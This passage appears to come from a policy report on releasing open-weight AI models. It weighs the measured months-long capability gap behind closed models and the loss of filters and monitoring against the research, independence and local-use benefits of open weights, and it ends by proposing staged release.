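Releasing a model's weights adds less risk when similar abilities are already available, and more when it puts new abilities beyond anyone's control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the strongest existing models could be larger.

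Other measures give somewhat different figures. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's index for that field. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public benchmarks may therefore understate how far open models lag.

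Because the gap between closed and open models is short, abilities that a company now protects with filters, monitoring and account bans may soon be available in open models, where none of those apply. The delay still provides some protection, because it gives others time to fix software, prepare defences and learn how people misuse the new abilities. A few months is not long for that, but the safeguards inside an open model have not been shown to delay a determined attacker even that long.

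### The case for open release

Open weights also have benefits that hosted access cannot fully provide. Nearly all the experiments on refusal described here required them, because outside researchers need access to a model's internals to add vectors to its activations or compute its gradients. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research on DeepSeek R1 that the model's release made possible. If only the companies that build models could run such tests, the public would have to rely on those companies' own reports of how robust the models are.

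Open weights also have practical and political benefits. Zingg and colleagues emphasise independence, because a provider cannot withdraw a model that runs on the user's own hardware, and the user can adapt it to local needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples that a commercial service might never support: a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Özcan and colleagues expect economic gains similar to those from open-source software but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

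Some of these benefits do not require releasing the most capable models. The model that diagnoses cassava disease fits on a phone. Safety research is a harder case, because refusal may work differently in larger models and researchers need to study the systems whose failures would matter most. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, with wider access for models whose developers can show that the risks are manageable. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

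Staged release can provide some of the research benefit of open weights before the decision becomes irreversible. A developer can first give selected outsiders access to the weights, or let them run perturbation and fine-tuning experiments on the developer's servers. If they find that a simple edit exposes a dangerous ability, the developer can still choose not to publish the weights.
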